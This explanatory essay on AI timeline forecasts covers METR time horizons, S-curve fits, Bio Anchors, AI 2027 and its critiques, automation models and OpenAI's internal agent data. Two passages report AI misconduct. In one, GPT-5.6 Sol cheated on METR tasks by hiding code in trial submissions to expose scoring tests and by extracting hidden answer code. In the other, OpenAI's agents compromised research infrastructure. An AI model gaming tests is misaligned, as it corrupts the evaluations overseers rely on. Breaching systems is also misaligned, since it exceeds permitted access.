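### Requiring 80% or 99% success

Raising the required success rate delays the forecast date by an amount that depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, which varies greatly between models. Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four hours, according to the chart Naam reproduces. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, almost eleven times shorter.

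With Mythos Preview's ratio, requiring 80% success adds two doublings to the forecast. That takes seven months at the current pace, or 13 months if each doubling takes 196 days. With Opus 4.5's ratio, the requirement adds 12 months at the current pace, or 22 at the slower one.

The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models, but this doesn't show that reliability had stopped improving. Kwa explains that METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the curve flattens and the model's 80% horizon can fall, even if the model does no worse on easier tasks.

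At a 99% success rate, the estimates become almost meaningless. Extending the fitted curves gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes for Mythos Preview and about seven seconds for Opus 4.5. At the current pace, using the Mythos Preview curve would delay the forecast by two years, and using the Opus 4.5 curve would delay it by nearly three and a half. At the 196-day rate, the delays would be about three and a half years and six years, respectively.

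METR does not publish 99% horizons. Kwa estimates that measuring them would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would score 98% and its 99% horizon would be zero. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace to those at lower rates, but it has no data to confirm this.

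How reliable AGI needs to be is a separate question. Kwa accepts that some tasks are not worth automating below about 98% success, especially when mistakes are costly and hard to detect. But people don't achieve 99% success on year-long projects. METR cites research suggesting that they fail between one in 200 and one in 100 of even trivial tasks.

### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would score its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

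METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but METR then had no results for several of its most informative long tasks.

None of these choices is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure could underrate it, while counting the attempts as successes rewards it for finding faults in the test. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from June 2026, the lowest figure implies a horizon of one working year in September 2028, and the highest implies one by about May 2027.

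METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was sensible, but because METR used the trend to decide which interpretation was plausible, the result can't count as fresh evidence for the trend.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve

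Even perfect measurements might not reveal that growth was going to stop. In the standard model of an S-curve, a quantity h approaches a ceiling K, and its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling it has reached:

growth rate = r × (1 − h/K)

When h is much smaller than K, the growth rate is almost exactly r, and the curve looks exponential. The slowdown becomes obvious only when little growth remains.

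| Share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time, if 3.6 months at the start | Most doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6 months | 6.6 |
| 10% | 4.0 months | 3.3 |
| 25% | 4.8 months | 2.0 |
| 50% | 7.2 months | 1.0 |

METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, or about 3.5 to 5.3 months. The first three rows of the table all fit inside it. If the horizon is now 40 hours and its ceiling is 400 hours, about ten working weeks, growth would be only 10% slower than at the start. METR could not detect that slowdown, yet no model would ever reach a horizon of one working year. The forecast requires a ceiling more than 50 times the present horizon. No measurement of growth so far could establish that, because growth would be only 2% slower when the horizon is at 2% of its ceiling.

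Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. They put the curve's inflection point, after which growth levels off, at 6 June 2025. Their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison unfairly favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising errors in the horizons, while METR minimised errors in the logarithms of the horizons. On the unlogged scale, missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by 10% counts over six times as much as missing an early GPT-4's five minutes by a factor of two, so a few recent models largely determine the fit. The S-curve also has an extra adjustable parameter, and the team tested it only on the data used to fit it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say they wanted to show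 how fragile exponential forecasts are, rather than make a rigorous forecast of their own.

METR generally answers such proposals by saying that it has seen no slowdown, and that small differences in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular S-curve, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling or that the ceiling is far away.

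Later models provided a better test, and the simple S-curve failed it within months. An S-curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. The best horizons in METR's old data were roughly 100 minutes in June 2025, so the fitted ceiling must have been between three and four hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and even the bottom of its interval was five hours.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complicated model, in which a system's capability is the product of its basic language ability and its skill at reasoning step by step, which companies began to train explicitly in 2024. Each part follows its own S-curve. The team put the first inflection in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. They also proved that the product of several staggered S-curves can keep growing until the last one levels off. METR's steady trend could therefore come from a series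 of separate breakthroughs, each driving growth as the gains from an earlier one slow.

This makes Metz's objection about a missing idea testable, since growth should fade after mid-2026 unless another breakthrough arrives. The model's forecast stays close to METR's original line until July 2026, when that line reaches about eight hours, and then the forecast flattens. Mythos Preview had already reached about 16 hours in the spring, so the forecast was too low. METR's November results show no sign of the predicted plateau either, although a doubling time fitted over a long period could hide a slowdown that began in the summer. Ge and colleagues also concede that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, and on their account anyone who extends the line is betting that breakthroughs will remain common.

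A future plateau on METR's chart would also be ambiguous. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth so far, but point out that difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond the present range. Horizons could stall while models improve as fast as before if tasks that take several weeks are unexpectedly hard for AI, or rise sharply without any unusual improvement in the models if those tasks are unexpectedly easy.

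## Models that project computing power and automated AI research

Some forecasters model the causes of AI progress directly. Their models can describe how the growth rate would change if companies ran short of chips, or if AI took over part of the research that improves AI, which a line through past time horizons can't show. But these models need many more inputs than a straight line does, and the forecasters have to guess most of them.

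### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra published the best-known early model in 2020. Biological Anchors, or Bio Anchors for short, forecast the arrival of AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The method had three parts:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI. Cotra made several guesses from biology, for example by assuming that the AI would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain, and took a weighted average.
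2. Project the effective compute that a developer could afford each year. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so it grows when companies spend more, when chips get cheaper and when researchers find more efficient methods.
3. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

If growth is steady, the last step is a single division:

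years = log(required ÷ available now) / log(yearly growth factor)

OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 calculations to train. A target that needed 10^33, or ten billion times as many, would be ten years away if effective compute grew tenfold a year, and almost 17 years away if it grew fourfold a year.

Cotra's median was around 2050. Earlier forecasters had also compared computers with brains, with mixed results. According to the AI Futures Project, Hans Moravec used the brain's processing speed in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Cotra's main innovations were to estimate the computing power needed to train a brain-like system, rather than to run one, and to account for improvements in algorithms.

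Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thinks Cotra was right that more computing power would drive progress, and nearly right about how much companies would spend on it. Her largest error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas later data from Epoch AI put the gain at 200%. Over ten years, training becomes 14 times as efficient at the first rate and 59,000 times as efficient at the second. Cotra also left out the growing length of training runs. With both corrections, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year.

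Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mostly from a study of image recognition. Researchers had compared six models from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed to match the oldest one, AlexNet, halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on an AI that doesn't exist yet. Later work found that the rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input.

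In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model to let AI speed up AI research. By Alexander's figures, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The AI Futures Project reports that newer data on computing power and algorithms bring the date from Davidson's model forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Alexander calls Cotra's original median implausible, but his evidence concerns only the growth of effective compute. It grew faster than Cotra projected, so her method would now give an earlier date. Nobody has tested whether the brain is a good guide to how much compute AGI requires, and an error in that assumption could make the forecast too early or too late.

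### The AI 2027 model

*AI 2027* bases its forecast on a benchmark rather than on comparisons with the human brain. Its model, published in April 2025, estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two versions extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon, which then stood at 15 minutes and, in the forecasters' median estimate, doubled every 4.5 months. Eli Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic guessed six weeks.

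They gave exponential growth a weight of about 45%. Another 45% went to superexponential growth, in which the doubling time itself shrinks, and the remainder to growth that slows down. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If T is the first doubling time and d is the ratio between successive ones, n doublings take:

T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

With T at 4.5 months and d at 0.9, the two thresholds give these waiting times, taking a working year as 2,000 hours:

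| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six working weeks (250 hours) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic over the threshold changes the forecast date by more than two years under exponential growth, but by eight months under superexponential growth, because the later doublings happen so quickly. Assuming superexponential growth therefore brings the date forward and also makes the forecast much less sensitive to the threshold, its least certain part.

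The model then accounted for AI's help with research. In Lifland's version, AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 by the time a superhuman coder arrived. With every input at its median, the forecast was January 2027 if growth was superexponential and September 2028 if it was exponential.

### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model after reading its code. He mainly criticized the superexponential curve. As n grows, the formula above approaches T / (1 − d), which is 45 months here. The horizon is infinite after that time whatever its starting value, so an AI that started with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that started with 15 minutes.

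The forecasters had also set d at 0.9, with no allowance for uncertainty. At 0.95, the infinite horizon arrives after 90 months instead of 45, and at 0.85 it arrives after 30. Past data could not settle which trajectory was right. titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable parameters, and both matched closely. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months.

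He then ran the model backwards. It implied that AI had slowed AI research to about 0.6 times its normal speed in 2022, although the forecasters believed that AI had sped it up slightly. For the other version of the model, the forecasters had fitted a curve to scores on a test of research engineering, but titotal found that the simulation used date ranges that each forecaster had entered by hand instead of this fit. Lifland told him that the fit had informed those ranges.

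In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, a detailed reply published in December 2025, the AI Futures Project accepted that the backward run had exposed a bug. The code was supposed to interpolate the speed-up minus one, but it interpolated the whole speed-up. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the intended method gives a speed-up of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, but the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. The simulation therefore greatly overstated AI's early contribution.

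Fixing this bug moved Lifland's median nine months later. Combined with corrections from Peter Johnson, another critic, and a few from the group itself, the fix moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The group paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

It kept the superexponential curve. On the nanosecond example, it replied that how easily a horizon doubles should depend on how capable AI already is. If today's horizon were 15 nanoseconds, today's doubling time would be longer too, and the whole curve would shift to the right. This answer is consistent, but it makes the date depend on two numbers, T and d, which the forecasters had to estimate from a few noisy data points and their own judgement.

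titotal also objected to people basing life decisions on such a model. Lifland's answer was that they can't avoid relying on some date. Someone who starts law school without thinking about AGI has in effect assumed that it is far away. This is a good argument for having a forecast, though not for trusting its precision. A reader who had planned around the original median would have been planning around a date that the authors themselves later moved by 27 months.

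### The AI Futures Model

By the end of December 2025 the group had replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding and becomes an Automated Coder. In the second, it matches the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from the results, a skill called research taste, and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, it improves itself without needing human researchers, which may lead to superintelligence within months or stall until companies build more computing power. Better research taste alone would keep progress accelerating in 38% of Lifland's simulations, but not in his median case.

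In the new model, the horizon grows with effective compute instead of with time, so progress slows if companies run short of chips and quickens if AI speeds up research. Each doubling of the horizon now requires d times as many powers of ten of effective compute as the one before. The group's median for d was 0.92, so the tenth doubling needs less than half as many powers of ten as the first.

The forecast became much later. With median inputs, the old model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke the difference down by cause:

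| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| New estimates of parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments counted as a limit | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this came from horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from better modelling. For instance, the old model had inadvertently ignored the tendency of software improvements to become harder to find.

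The new model is still very sensitive to d. One reader of the public version changed only d, from 0.92 to 1, which makes growth exponential. The date for superintelligence moved from July 2034 to after 2045. With inputs the group had chosen to reproduce the 2027 scenario, raising d from 0.85 to 1 moved that date from December 2027 to November 2034. Daniel Kokotajlo found a smaller effect on the Automated Coder, which pure exponential growth delayed by five years, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030.

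### Whether AGI implies an infinite time horizon

The main argument for setting d below 1 is theoretical. METR defines a task's length by how long people take to complete it. An AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length should succeed at least 80% of the time on all of them, so it would have no finite 80% horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must become infinite at that amount. Exponential growth would keep the horizon finite at any finite amount of compute, so growth must at some stage become faster than exponential.

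Lifland adds a second reason for expecting later doublings of a horizon to come more easily. Doubling it from one minute to two takes more specialised knowledge, he argues, but doubling it from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly takes better planning and error correction, which are much the same from one long project to another.

The reader who tested d objected that tasks can be long for two reasons. Some need ideas that weaker minds would miss, and greater intelligence solves that problem. Others just have many steps, and each step risks a mistake that ruins the project. If an AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a mistake in each hour of human-equivalent work, its chance of finishing n hours is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 80% after 223 hours. Halving the error rate doubles this 80% horizon to about 446 hours, and only an error rate of zero makes it infinite. If developers kept halving the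 error rate at regular intervals, the horizon would grow exponentially forever.

Lifland had also considered randomness, imagining a human coder sped up a hundredfold, with time for 100 attempts at a project. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 87%. But this works only if the coder can recognise which attempt succeeded, which is much harder for a year-long project than for a program with automatic tests. Lifland also wasn't sure whether the chance per attempt would rise or fall as projects get longer. If it keeps falling, 100 attempts will eventually not be enough.

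Even if the horizon does become infinite one day, a forecaster can't infer the current value of d from that. Lifland concedes that growth could stay exponential until AI is very close to that point. He set d at 0.92 partly by judging how much harder he found each doubling in his own coding work. He expected the acceleration to begin when horizons reached somewhere between weeks and months, and he rejected 0.7 because it fitted past results poorly.

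The acceleration that METR has measured since 2024 can't settle the question either. In December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned against treating it as superexponential growth, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, which the theory gives no reason to expect. He thought it more likely that companies had expanded reinforcement learning very quickly and would soon have to slow down.

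### A model without time horizons

Thomas Kwa found that changing d alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and he doubted that anyone could measure it well enough. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he left out time horizons and cut the number of parameters from 33 to eight. His model has two equations:

growth of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

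f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency and C is computing power, so C × S is effective compute. L is human labour, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can automate. As f rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, so their labour counts double at 50% automation and a hundredfold at 99%. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and computing power, while β is how much harder software improvements become as S grows. E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises after that.

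Under the second equation, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v) for automation to rise from 50% to 99%. Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor ranges from about 1,000 to 240 million. At his starting growth rates, 5-fold a year for software and 2.6-fold for computing power, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If AI could automate half of AI research in January 2026, which is the top of his range, reaching 99% would take 2.7 years with the smallest factor and 7.5 with the largest. These figures leave out both the acceleration from automation and the slower growth in computing power that Kwa expects after 2029.

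Kwa's median date for 99% automation of AI research was 2032. He deliberately excluded superexponential growth, and his AI never automates every task, so a date in the early 2030s doesn't require an infinite horizon. He thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down. That is a strong claim for a model he built in about 15 hours, with inputs he calls educated guesses. He also expects that nobody can test the model on earlier data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

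### The uplift and revenue methods

The AI Futures Project also looked for a better measure than time horizons. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave most weight to coding uplift, the speed-up for programmers in Kokotajlo's simple model. Since the uplift minus one grows exponentially in that model, the wait is:

months = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

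Kokotajlo's inputs, a rise from 2 to a threshold of 20 with a doubling time of five months, give a date of May 2028. An advantage of this method is that the date depends little on the threshold. Using the full model's median threshold of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months.

The present uplift matters a great deal more. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 lies between very different sources. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff had estimated their own uplift at 4, on average. Starting from August 2026, with Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, the estimates give these dates:

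| Present uplift | Doublings to reach 20 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (METR, low end) | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 (METR, high end) | 6.6 | Spring 2029 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff) | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

The doubling time also comes from the Anthropic surveys. Staff estimates of the uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 over seven months, so the uplift minus one grew twelvefold, which is 3.6 doublings of about two months each. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, released within that period, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five months, deferring to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

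They argue that exaggeration by the staff would distort the doubling time only if the exaggeration had grown worse. That is true if the staff always overstate the gain by the same factor. But because the calculation subtracts one from the uplift, the result is sensitive to small errors in the first survey. If the true uplift had been 1.5 then instead of 1.25, the gain would have grown sixfold instead of twelvefold, and the doubling time would have been almost 40% longer.

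The third method uses revenue. So far, the revenue of the leading AI company has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess the revenue of a company that has just built an Automated Coder. They expect revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold.

Kokotajlo's estimates from uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that he guessed the parameters before calculating the results. The agreement is some evidence for the date, but the methods aren't independent. Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all of them, and each method determines only the level of effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. They all use the same projection for when companies will reach that level.

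### How the forecasts moved between April 2025 and November 2026

A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the group's first comparison of its scenario with events, asked how much its estimates swing with each new data point. They have swung a lot:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) |
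| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Automated Coder |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher |

The milestones differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The last change is larger than it looks, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder. Brendan Halstead also moved to 2027, from a median of January 2029 in his first forecast in August.

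Even in April 2025, few of the scenario's authors expected its events on schedule. Alexander, one of them, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, though 2027 was still his single most likely year. Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers later mistook the new website's default forecast, which used Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's view.

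The November revision was the most abrupt. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7 (2^0.8 is about 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

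Speeding up progress by 1.7 is much harder than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power. In Kwa's equation, if α is 0.25, which is within his range, labour would have to count for about eight times as much. The group therefore concluded that it had badly underestimated automation, and it forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher again in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
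|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend uplift as reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

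All three now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

The earliest date in the table deserves the least trust. The group took it from a model that had just failed, after throwing out more than 96% of the simulations and keeping a few extreme ones. When the group also required the simulations to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date became later. The group looked for the reason its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations avoid that problem, but several rely on Anthropic's reports about its own work.

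The forecast also relies heavily on the 1.7 figure, and METR's range for the total acceleration was wide, from 1.3 to 3. If the true value were 1.3 and AI were responsible for the same share, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising in August.

Some of these revisions responded to new evidence, as forecasts should. In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected progress to slow within a year or two. When it didn't, and METR's new results implied faster doubling, he and Lifland moved their medians about a year and a half earlier. The group also publishes its reasons, so readers can separate measurements from judgement. In April, for instance, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Under exponential growth with a four-month doubling time,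 that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

But most of the five-year delay in 2025 came from fixing the model. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information that he expected would move his forecast somewhat earlier within a few months. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should normally make part of that revision immediately. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027. Less than three months later, he thought the more demanding milestone would probably arrive that year.

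The direction of the revisions since January 2026 is therefore better evidence than any of the forecast dates. New measurements have repeatedly shown faster progress than the group expected, and it has moved its forecasts accordingly. How far each forecast moved depended largely on quantities nobody can measure well, such as the present uplift, AI's share of the acceleration, and d. A two-year error in any single median would not be surprising.

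The latest forecast will be easier to check than the earlier ones, because it can be judged by whether a Superhuman AI Researcher exists by the end of 2027. But a deliberate slowdown would make that check unreliable, and the forecasters are urging the companies to agree to one.

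## AI at work inside companies compared with the benchmarks

Any forecast that starts from METR's chart assumes that success at self-contained tasks with automatic scoring carries over to ordinary work. In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing figures on how often AI agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them, and Google soon released a similar chart. At both companies, agents become unreliable on much shorter tasks than METR's results suggest. Yet METR studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before. These findings are compatible because an agent that often needs help can still save its user a lot of time.

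### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, posted on 6 September 2026, covered January to July. OpenAI grouped its researchers' requests by the estimated time a human would need, whereas METR times people doing the tasks. An AI agent classified the outcomes. OpenAI kept only requests whose outcome the classifier could establish, and left out of its graph any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

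Dropping the uncertain cases probably removed some of the vaguest work. If so, OpenAI's sample leans towards tasks with clear outcomes, as benchmarks do, and agents may do worse on tasks without them.

In the September figures, a task counted as a success even if a human had helped the agent. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition allows for human direction, the announcement is not evidence that agents can complete a task of several days alone.

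On 18 November OpenAI published a second post under the same main title, which gave success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rates varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

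| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

Because of these differences, the overall success rate can rise even if agents don't improve. Suppose researchers gave agents only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs and writing code to run finished models. Agents would succeed at 36% of the tasks if monitoring made up a fifth of them, and at 52% if it made up half.

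OpenAI warned of this problem, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). OpenAI's September post supports the warning, since technical help and monitoring, the two uses at which agents succeed most often, were among those that had grown most since January. But researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level work, which would lower the success rate. Comparing tasks of similar length removes some of these effects, though a three-hour monitoring job is still much easier for an agent than three hours of coding. The doubling from 23% to 46% is therefore good evidence that researchers get more finished work from agents, but weaker evidence of how much the agents improved.

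OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable despite the failures. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. In one survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer paired with a 2024 model. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if a researcher can run several at once and discard the failed attempts.

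People still supplied most of the ideas. Infobae reports that researchers attributed every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra to humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of its November post, some staff who handle the first stage of training worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff working on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed all their ideas to people.

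### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam used these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the forecasters' charts are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Forecasters using the Epoch Capabilities Index infer 80% horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as his estimates. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

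OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of Naam's figure. The logarithmic midpoints of the two ranges are 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. If METR's logistic curve passes through the two October rates at those lengths, it crosses 50% at 2 hours 13 minutes and 80% at 16 minutes. The match with Naam's figure is partly luck, because the curve must be extended far below two hours to reach 80%, and Naam had raised his own estimate to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Still, the calculation shows that an 80% horizon of minutes is plausible given OpenAI's data.

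Some of the gap may come from different ways of measuring human time. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on METR's own software. OpenAI describes its task lengths only as estimates of how long a human would take. If those estimates are for its own researchers, its 16-minute tasks might take a newcomer between 80 minutes and almost five hours. That would shrink the gap from 33-fold to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam accepts that experts can be up to ten times faster but objects that his gaps are larger than that.

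The rest probably comes from the work itself. Lee notes that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that the goal can change, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. METR's tasks mostly lack these difficulties. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, but experts disagree about what the difference means.

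Naam acknowledges that exponential growth closes even large gaps quickly. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's latest rate of one every 3.6 months. Google's gap would take 19 months to close, and a hundredfold gap two years. If AI's performance at work trails the benchmarks by a fixed interval, a forecast of summer 2028 moves to early 2030, which is a substantial correction but would not reassure anybody worried about AGI.

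The reply works only if horizons at work double as fast as horizons on benchmarks. Naam denies this. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict, so the gap has been widening.

OpenAI's rates for March and October partly support him. The upper two rows of this table use the same curve as before. The lower two show the results if a tenth of the requests at every length were impossible to fulfil, which means dividing each success rate by 0.9.

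| Horizon at OpenAI | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, rates as published | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80%, rates as published | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50%, a tenth of requests impossible | 1 hour | 3 hours | 4.4 months |
| 80%, a tenth of requests impossible | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |

The length of task that agents at OpenAI can complete with 50% success has grown only a little more slowly than METR's trend. At 80% success, it has hardly grown if the published rates are taken at face value. This is because success rates rose by a larger factor on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length.

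The slow growth at an 80% success rate is much less certain than the growth at 50%. Allowing for a few impossible requests halves the 80% doubling time. Naam also allowed for such requests and says his conclusions barely changed, and he had monthly data, which are better than two points. But nobody knows how many of the requests were impossible, and estimates at high success rates are very sensitive to that number.

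The months he chose were also unusual. In July, after its agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system and then restored it with tighter restrictions. In August, it confined work with GPT-6 Astra to more secure environments. These measures may have made agents less useful for a while. Google published data for only one period, so its chart can't show whether the slowdown is general.

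A long forecast depends heavily on the choice of success rate. Extrapolated from OpenAI's October figures, the 50% horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in late 2030. The 80% horizon would get there in 2046 at the slower rate, or in early 2036 with the allowance for impossible requests. Seven months of data can't support a forecast of either two years or twenty, but the comparison weakens the assumption that higher reliability will follow within a year of the first successes.

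### Randomised trials and tasks that need judgement

Company records cover only work that employees chose to give to AI, and they don't show how long the same work would have taken without it. A randomised trial can make that comparison. In early 2025 METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but tasks with AI took 19% longer. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

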